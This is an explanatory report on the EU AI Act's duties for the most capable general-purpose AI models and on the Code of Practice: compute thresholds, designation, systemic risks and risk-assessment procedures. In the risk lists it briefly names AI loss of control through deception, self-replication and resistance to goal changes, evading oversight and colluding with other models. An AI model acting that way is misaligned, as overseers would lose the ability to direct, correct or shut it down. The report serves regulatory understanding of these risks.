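# Legal mandates to evaluate general-purpose AI models for systemic risk: the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

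## What does EU law require of the most capable AI models?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with finished products. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for software in sensitive areas like hiring, credit and policing. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it. Under Article 55, companies with the most capable models must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

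The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

### Models, products and the AI Office

In the Act, a model is the trained network before anyone has built an application around it. To count as general-purpose, it must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fit into many different downstream systems. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, cites a rough criterion in the Act's preamble. By that criterion, a model with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should qualify if its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The Commission now uses a different working test,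 under which a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

An AI system is the product that people use. Suppose a recruitment firm rents access to a large model and builds a tool that ranks CVs. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm will owe duties based on the tool's purpose. The model's developer owes separate duties, which apply to the model "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use", as the European Commission put it. The recruitment firm could hardly take over these duties, since it cannot inspect the training of a model it only rents. A company can owe both sets of duties, as OpenAI does because it develops models and runs ChatGPT on them.

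The two layers are harder to separate in practice. A safety filter, for instance, is often in the software around a model rather than in the model itself. The Commission acknowledged in the same document that the question of which measures belong at which layer mattered for the Code. The Code addresses this in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an unofficial copy from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Companies that sign accept that a model's assessment should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software the model may be connected to and the computing power available when it runs.

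The duties fall on the "provider", which the amended Act defines as the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider that offers its model in the EU has the same duties wherever it is based, so they apply to American and Chinese developers as well as French ones.

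The regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, and every reference to the AI Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models, so a developer answers to one supervisor instead of 27 national ones. National authorities supervise most finished products, but the AI Office handles many of those in which one company makes both the model and the product. The AI Office had 145 staff in the summer of 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific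 adviser.

### The four duties

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market or on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. The Commission's examples include help with building chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

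Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the provision. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and providers must keep a record of it. Article 55 doesn't list specific tests, set a pass mark, or require anyone outside the company to run the tests. Because the state of the art changes, an evaluation that was good enough in 2025 may well not be good enough two years later.

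**Assess and mitigate systemic risk.** This is the broadest of the four duties, and evaluation is mostly a means of meeting it. Providers must assess possible systemic risks "at Union level" and their sources, and reduce those risks, whether they arise from developing, releasing or using the model. Article 55 doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes acceptable.

The word "development" in this duty is in tension with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In March 2025 the European Commission took the view that some duties still apply during that period, and said the AI Office expected to start talking to developers early in a model's development. It argued, reasonably, that developers plan and book the computing power for a large training run well in advance, so they know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.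 They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. How much a developer must do before release is less clear, and the Commission promised further clarification at the time.

**Report serious incidents.** Providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

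- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers must ensure "an adequate level" of **cybersecurity** for the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. The main concern is theft, because someone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't undo that with a software update. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which reproduces the Code's commitments, companies that sign the Code are exempt from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose parameters the public can already download, since a thief would gain little. For other models, the commitment lasts until the company publishes the parameters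 or securely deletes them.

The Act's confidentiality rules cover information that the regulator obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets. This protection matters to the companies because competitors and attackers could also use a candid account of what a model can do.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the four duties briefly, leaving open questions such as how many tests are required, who should run them, and how long before release. Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill in the detail.

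The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts in computer science, AI governance and law as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, along with representatives of member states and outside observers. Over about nine months, the chairs repeatedly collected comments and wrote drafts. The third draft was out by March 2025, with one more round to come. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May, which left companies a little over three weeks before the duties began.

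The chairs can fairly be called independent, but the AI Office ran the process and AI companies commented on the drafts. In a statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter described difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints. They also called their own work the best framework of its kind in the world, and asked the Commission to have it reviewed regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

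The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while Safety and Security applies only to models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Under the main ones, a company writes a Framework, a document on how it will manage systemic risk across its models. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them (partly through evaluations), decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report describing what it did. The other commitments cover responsibilities inside the company, incident reporting and record-keeping.

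Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The Code gives no such presumption. According to its opening text, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find that a signatory following the Code does not comply with the Act.

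Signing does bring softer benefits. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories will have less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways. The AI Office may take adherence into account when it monitors a company, and the Commission may count the company's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine. Signatories also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

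The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. Under the original Act the Commission could have gone further and approved it by a formal legal act, giving it general validity across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed that option. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. They left a loose end, because Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code of practice. The amending regulation's preamble deals with this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for Article 55(2).)

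A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same four duties as one that does. Where there is no harmonised standard, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. Article 55 does not define "adequate". In its March 2025 answers, the Commission said it expected these means to be adequate, effective and proportionate, and that they might include reporting to the AI Office.

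### Who signed and who refused

By August 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list. The safety chapter has so far had a practical effect only for signatories with systemic-risk models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

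xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For transparency and copyright it has to show compliance by alternative means.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in a LinkedIn post in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. A year later, Soares reported that Meta had still not signed.

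The second complaint has some merit, since the Code covers matters that Article 55 does not, such as a company's "risk culture". Before the Code was final, the Commission's position was that extra commitments are legitimate where providers need them to comply effectively, and a company that dislikes them can comply by other means. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to reconcile with refusing to sign, because a non-signatory has no agreed description of what will satisfy the regulator.

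### The timetable

The Act took effect in stages, and different dates apply to models and to products.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers |
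| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

For the first year, then, the duties were binding but the Commission could not investigate a breach, order a remedy or impose a fine.

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2027 to comply for models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs of the safety chapter named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Models that first reached the market after 2 August 2025 get no grace period. Because companies replace their leading models quickly, the grace period probably matters less each month.

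The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the August 2025 start date for the duties on general-purpose models and the 2027 deadline for older models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people widely describe the amendments as a postponement, which is accurate for high-risk systems. Lawmakers moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

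## Which models are covered, and which risks count as systemic?

The four duties in Article 55 apply only to systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as amended up to July 2026, a model enters that class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

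A developer can't easily make that comparison before the model exists, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. Compute is only a rough predictor, but a company can calculate it in advance.

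A model must be general-purpose to be covered. One that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather is not covered, even if its training took a lot of compute.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run, the long initial run that builds its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The notice should give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how it was made. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep track of the compute used as training continues. The Commission treats everything a company builds on one pre-training run as a single model, before and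 after release, so a model can be outside the systemic-risk class at launch and enter it after a year of further training.

These guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them is taking a risk.

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a company whose model crosses the threshold argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The company carries the burden of proof. It should send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones available and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A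 model at 1.2 × 10^25 should therefore have a better case than one at 10^26, and its case should improve as more advanced models appear.

In the European Commission's view, a company can't contest the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because a model with good filters still poses the risk, and the filters count towards the duty to mitigate it. This seems right, because otherwise a company could escape the duties by promising safeguards that nobody had checked. The duties continue while the company contests the classification, and end only when the Commission tells the company that it accepts its arguments. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

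The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning (a "qualified alert") from the Scientific Panel. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which reprints them, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy of training) and the types of input and output. The European Commission's answers of March 2025 also mention capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission has said in an FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

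A company whose model the Commission has designated on these criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to notify it as required. That developer risks a fine, and its duties apply from when the model met the condition, not from the Commission's decision.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list appears to be public. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (July 2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of affected models, but did not distinguish systemic-risk models from other general-purpose ones.

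### Counting the compute

For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, estimated as 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, cites a similar estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 for a real model, Meta's Llama 3 405B.

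A company can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one of its example models, the European Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

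The guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30% either way. The 70-billion-parameter model would stay under the threshold even if the true figure were 30% higher. However, the simple formula covers only training, and the legal total is wider in some respects.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the company throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
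| Earlier training of existing weights (learned parameters) that go into the model | Training a larger "parent" model for distillation |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

These rules can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion tokens are text the company produced privately with a 400-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 operations. The total is now 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Under the wording of the guidelines, the same model would fall below the threshold if that text were public.

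### What the threshold misses

Many recent models do better when they work through a problem at length before answering. This uses more compute at inference, when the model runs, but Article 51 counts only training compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a lot in capability. Signatories of the Code consider inference compute only later, in the risk assessment.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a second way around the threshold. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute, and the large model's training doesn't count toward the small model's total, as the table shows. Digital Magazin makes the broader criticism that an efficient model below the threshold could have more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above it. The European Commission concedes that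 compute is an "imperfect proxy". In its March 2025 answers, it also accepted that models under the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools).

The Act still covers these models on paper, because the test in Article 51 is capability and the compute figure only creates a presumption. But until the Commission adopts further criteria, its guidelines require notification only when a model crosses the 10^25 compute threshold or when a company makes a large modification to a model already in the class. A company with a very capable distilled model might therefore be subject to all four duties but have no clear obligation to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to find the model on its own.

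*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a later answer on the European Commission's website, describes the duty more broadly, stating that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That fits the wording of Article 52 better than the guidelines do, but it gives a company less basis for calculating whether it must notify.

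The threshold can also cover too many models. As hardware and algorithms improve, 10^25 operations get cheaper, and models well behind the frontier will cross it. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the figure when necessary through a delegated act, which it can adopt without reopening the whole law. The July 2026 text still used 10^25. The European Commission (2025) reports that its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 on how to classify models. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of the resulting studies, examines a measure other than compute.

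A model can still be classified as systemic-risk if its parameters are public. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a reprint of the amended articles, confirms.

### Companies that modify another company's model

The European Commission treats a business that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Many businesses fine-tune models built by others, and without this limit a small software firm could owe the same duties as OpenAI.

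For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is 2.1 × 10^24. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 if it isn't. The Commission admits that few modifications reach these levels today, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

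A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model passes the test becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. If the company modified an ordinary model, its duties cover only the modification.

Compute is a worse guide to when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider than it is to how a model should be classified. Someone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model with a tiny amount of further training, far below the one-third threshold. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, which implies that the original provider should consider smaller ones. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the one-third figure as a presumption, with the degree of change still open to case-by-case assessment. On that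 reading, a small but dangerous modification could make whoever made it a provider, though the guidelines give no example of this.

A related rule applies when a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution. Anyone else who builds that model into a product for the EU market becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, even though they did not train it. This gives them a strong reason to check the licence.

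### What makes a risk systemic

A provider in the class must next decide which of its model's risks are systemic. Article 3(65) sets three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Harm that a much weaker model could cause just as easily doesn't qualify.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can come from the models' reach, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so nobody has to wait for the harm to happen.
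- It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that companies build on it and on to their users.

**Help with a pathogen.** Suppose a model can guide someone with little laboratory training through making and releasing a dangerous virus. The risk qualifies as systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, meaning that a search engine or a small model couldn't give the same help. The foreseeable effects on health and security are significant, even if the probability is low. Spread at scale is less obvious, since one attacker is enough. But every product built on the model has the same ability unless someone blocks it, and an epidemic would spread to people who never used the model.

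**Mass manipulation** could involve a political campaign using a model to hold millions of personal conversations and shift votes. Scale and effects on democracy and fundamental rights are easy to show. Specificity is harder, because people can produce crude propaganda with weak models or with none. A provider would have to ask whether its model persuades noticeably better than these alternatives, for example by adapting to each person over a long conversation. If it does, the risk probably qualifies as systemic. The risk of a chatbot talking one customer into a bad purchase would not qualify.

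**Bias in one hiring tool.** A recruitment firm's CV-ranking tool marks down older applicants. This seriously harms them and may well break discrimination law, but far simpler software can discriminate too, and the harm stays within one product. The risk therefore fails the tests of specificity and spread, and probably the test of market impact. The Act covers it under its separate rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on those systems, notes that putting a human in the process does not take a tool out of the high-risk category.

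Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers can put into many machines. By the same logic, the hiring case could change if the bias comes from the model itself. Hundreds of tools may then share the bias, and the impact and spread conditions start to look satisfied. The specificity condition is still hard to meet, because weaker models are biased too.

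### The risks the Code names

The Code saves signatories from having to argue four of these questions. In the Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that a signatory must identify as systemic for every covered model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to design, acquire or use such weapons.
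- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

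Of the systemic risks, cyber offence has the clearest recent example. Mondaq discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose strength in security seems to come from its general skill with software, since a model that understands complex code can also find and exploit its flaws. Anthropic restricted access to selected partners to reduce misuse. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a restriction counts as mitigation and is not a reason against classifying a model as having systemic risk.

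These four risks are a minimum. A signatory must also list other risks that could be systemic, under five headings that follow Article 3(65), from public health to society as a whole. The Code requires it to draw on a very broad set of examples. Several directly concern fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. Others include major accidents, public mental health, the environment, animal welfare (the Code's term is "non-human welfare"), economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material.

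The signatory then narrows the list. It checks the three conditions of Article 3(65) and considers six features that make a risk more likely to be systemic:

- it grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can strike quickly
- it can set off other risks
- it is hard to reverse
- a few people can cause disproportionate harm

The Code also lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning and evading oversight, and 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias and "colluding" with other AI models. A further 13 sources include the number of users and how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

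A provider therefore has to consider fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to conclude that its model poses a systemic risk to them. After considering bias or privacy, a provider can decide that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and do no further analysis, because the full assessment applies only to risks it has identified as systemic. It can't do that with cyber offence. A later section covers how a provider should look for dangers that appear on no list.

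### Is the definition too vague?

A company's lawyer could reasonably complain that Article 3(65) is impossible to test against. It puts no number on "significant" or "at scale", and it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by what the most advanced models can do at the time. The Commission says it does not regard this as a fixed level, and Technology's Legal Edge observes that the Commission keeps "broad interpretative leeway" over which models match the most advanced ones. Two careful companies could examine similar models and list different systemic risks, and each would face fines if the Commission disagreed with it. Engineers also cannot write a test for harm to "society as a whole".

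Defenders of the scheme reply that nobody has to rely on Article 3(65) alone. The 10^25 presumption usually settles which models are covered, and the Code translates the definition into named risks that are specific enough to test. An evaluator can measure whether a model finds exploitable flaws in software, or whether it helps a novice through a difficult laboratory step. Where there is doubt, signatories are instructed in the text by Samwald and colleagues to interpret the list in good faith, based on the probability and severity of harm. Some openness is also deliberate, because a precise list of dangers written in 2024 could have quickly become outdated.

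The reply is convincing for chemical and biological weapons and for cyber offence, where the harm is concrete and testers can compare people's performance with and without the model. It is weaker for manipulation, where it's hard to say when persuasion becomes "strategic distortion". Even for weapons, the Code uses phrases like "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", so someone still has to decide how much help counts as significant.

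The Act is vague about risks other than the four on the Code's list, so it is mostly up to the company to decide whether a risk to privacy or democracy, for example, meets the three conditions. A non-signatory such as Meta has more discretion, because the Code's list does not bind it. But it could hardly leave out biological weapons or loss of control, since the Act's preamble gives both as examples of systemic risk.

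## How must a provider assess a systemic risk and decide whether to release the model?

Once a provider has identified its model's systemic risks, it has to work out how large they are and whether it can release the model despite them. Article 55 only requires it to "assess and mitigate" them. In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald and colleagues set out a procedure for doing this, with numbered measures that signatories agree to follow.

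### The Framework

A company sets out its rules for accepting risk in its Framework (Measures 1.1 to 1.4), which must describe:

- the risk tiers and any other criteria by which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons for them
- the safeguards the company would need once a model reaches each tier
- the points in development at which it will run quick checks
- forecasts of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far
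- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead, and how
- who is responsible for what, and how the company will update the document

The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the compute threshold, so a company new to the systemic-risk class has at most six weeks from that point to finish the Framework. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

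After releasing a model, the company must review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. A serious incident or a planned change in how the company trains its models could be such a reason. In the review, the company must check whether the Framework suits the models it expects to develop and release over the next year, and whether staff have followed it. The company must record any departures and the reasons for them.

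Several large developers already had similar documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code with five of them, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template for companies without such a document. The template draws mainly on the Code.

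### Light checks and full assessments

During development, a signatory runs light checks, such as automated tests, at trigger points it has chosen in advance (Measure 1.2). A trigger point might be reaching a certain amount of training compute, finishing a development stage, giving the model new tools, or giving more people access to it. These checks don't have to meet the Code's quality standard for evaluations, which the next section covers. If the results look worrying, the signatory must widen the assessment or start a full one.

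Before releasing a model, the provider must complete a full assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. If it adds safeguards because a risk is too high, it has to start the assessment again.

The provider must repeat the process whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds (Measure 7.6). Such grounds include further training, access to more tools, more inference compute, a new kind of use, a serious incident or near miss, and a discovery that the original tests were poor. If the provider is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

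The provider must also reassess each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or the provider will release a more capable one in less than a month. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

A Joint Research Centre report on safety benchmarks similarly recommends reserving the most rigorous and costly evaluations for some models, selected by their safety benchmark results as well as their capabilities. However, it warns that safety benchmarks are still at an early stage. Under the Code, the company chooses the trigger points, so a bad choice could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until the full assessment before release.

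### From a scenario to an estimate

For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about (Measure 2.2). The Code doesn't fix their number or level of detail. The company then collects evidence that doesn't come from its own model (Measure 3.1). It might search incident databases, interview experts, look at what rival models can do, or survey people whom the risk could affect. It also tests the model itself (Measure 3.2).

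The company uses this evidence to model the risk, tracing the steps from the model to the harm in each scenario (Measure 3.3). Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a single word, such as "moderate".

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) overstates the Code's demands by describing quantitative risk indicators and thresholds for unacceptable risk as mandatory. The final text requires neither. The paper's criticism that companies get too little guidance on turning the requirements into a working system is more convincing, because the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" risk modelling without naming a method.

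Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show what a numerical method could look like. They built models of nine kinds of cyber-attack. In each, the expected yearly damage depends on four quantities:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each quantity without AI, using threat intelligence and past cases. Then they estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. For one kind of attack, nine security experts made these estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts made estimates at larger scale. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew random values from each person's range and combined them to give a spread of possible damage.

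In seven of the nine cases, the AI available at the time increased the estimated damage. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Because the estimate multiplies these uncertain quantities, the total is imprecise, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A company can already use the structure of the estimate, however, to see which assumption is responsible for the result.

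### Risk tiers and the safety margin

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares its findings with the risk tiers in its Framework (Measure 4.1). It must define each tier by what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or the risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The Code requires tiers for the four risks it names. For any other systemic risk, such as one to privacy, the company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk. The company must also judge the combined risk from all sources, although the Code gives no method for adding, say, a cyber risk to a biological one.

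Murray and colleagues criticise the usual industry practice of tying safeguards to capability thresholds. They argue that without measuring the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether that is enough. The Code partly avoids this problem by requiring signatories to estimate the risk and take the estimate into account. But a signatory could comply by defining its tiers purely by test scores, writing "moderate" as its estimate, and explaining only in general terms how the two relate.

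The company also has to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for three kinds of error:

- the source of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before
- the safeguards may fail, for instance because users find a way around them

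The Code sets no size for the margin, only that it must be "appropriate".

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before going further. It can hold the model back, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on the market, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a duty to restrict deployment or refrain from it, but the measure also covers continuing to develop the model and using it inside the company.

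### Forecasting the next tier

For each systemic risk that has tiers, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must make its best efforts to collect information that could improve the forecast.

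Suppose a company's best model is at the second of four tiers for biological weapons, and the company forecasts a 30% chance of reaching the third tier within six months and a 70% chance within a year. Since the Framework also lists the safeguards for that tier, both the company and the AI Office can see whether the safeguards are likely to be ready in time. If the safeguards need nine months of work, the company should start on them now.

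A forecast of when a company's models will reach the next risk tier is not very informative if the company sets that tier very far away. The company can honestly forecast that it won't get there for years, even while its models become much more dangerous within the current tier. The Code doesn't penalise companies for wrong forecasts. Doing so would be unwise, because companies would respond by forecasting very wide ranges. But a company that has been surprised by its own models several times has a poor argument for a thin safety margin.

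### Safeguards and security

The Code lists many optional safety measures (Measure 5.1). For example, a company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or open access gradually, starting with vetted users. The measures it chooses must withstand attempts to defeat them, given how the company releases the model. If anyone can download the model's parameters, a filter in the company's own software would do little, because users can run the model without it.

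If the decision to release depends heavily on one safeguard, the company has to test that safeguard in correspondingly greater depth (Appendix 3.3). This includes trying to break it and estimating whether it will become less effective later.

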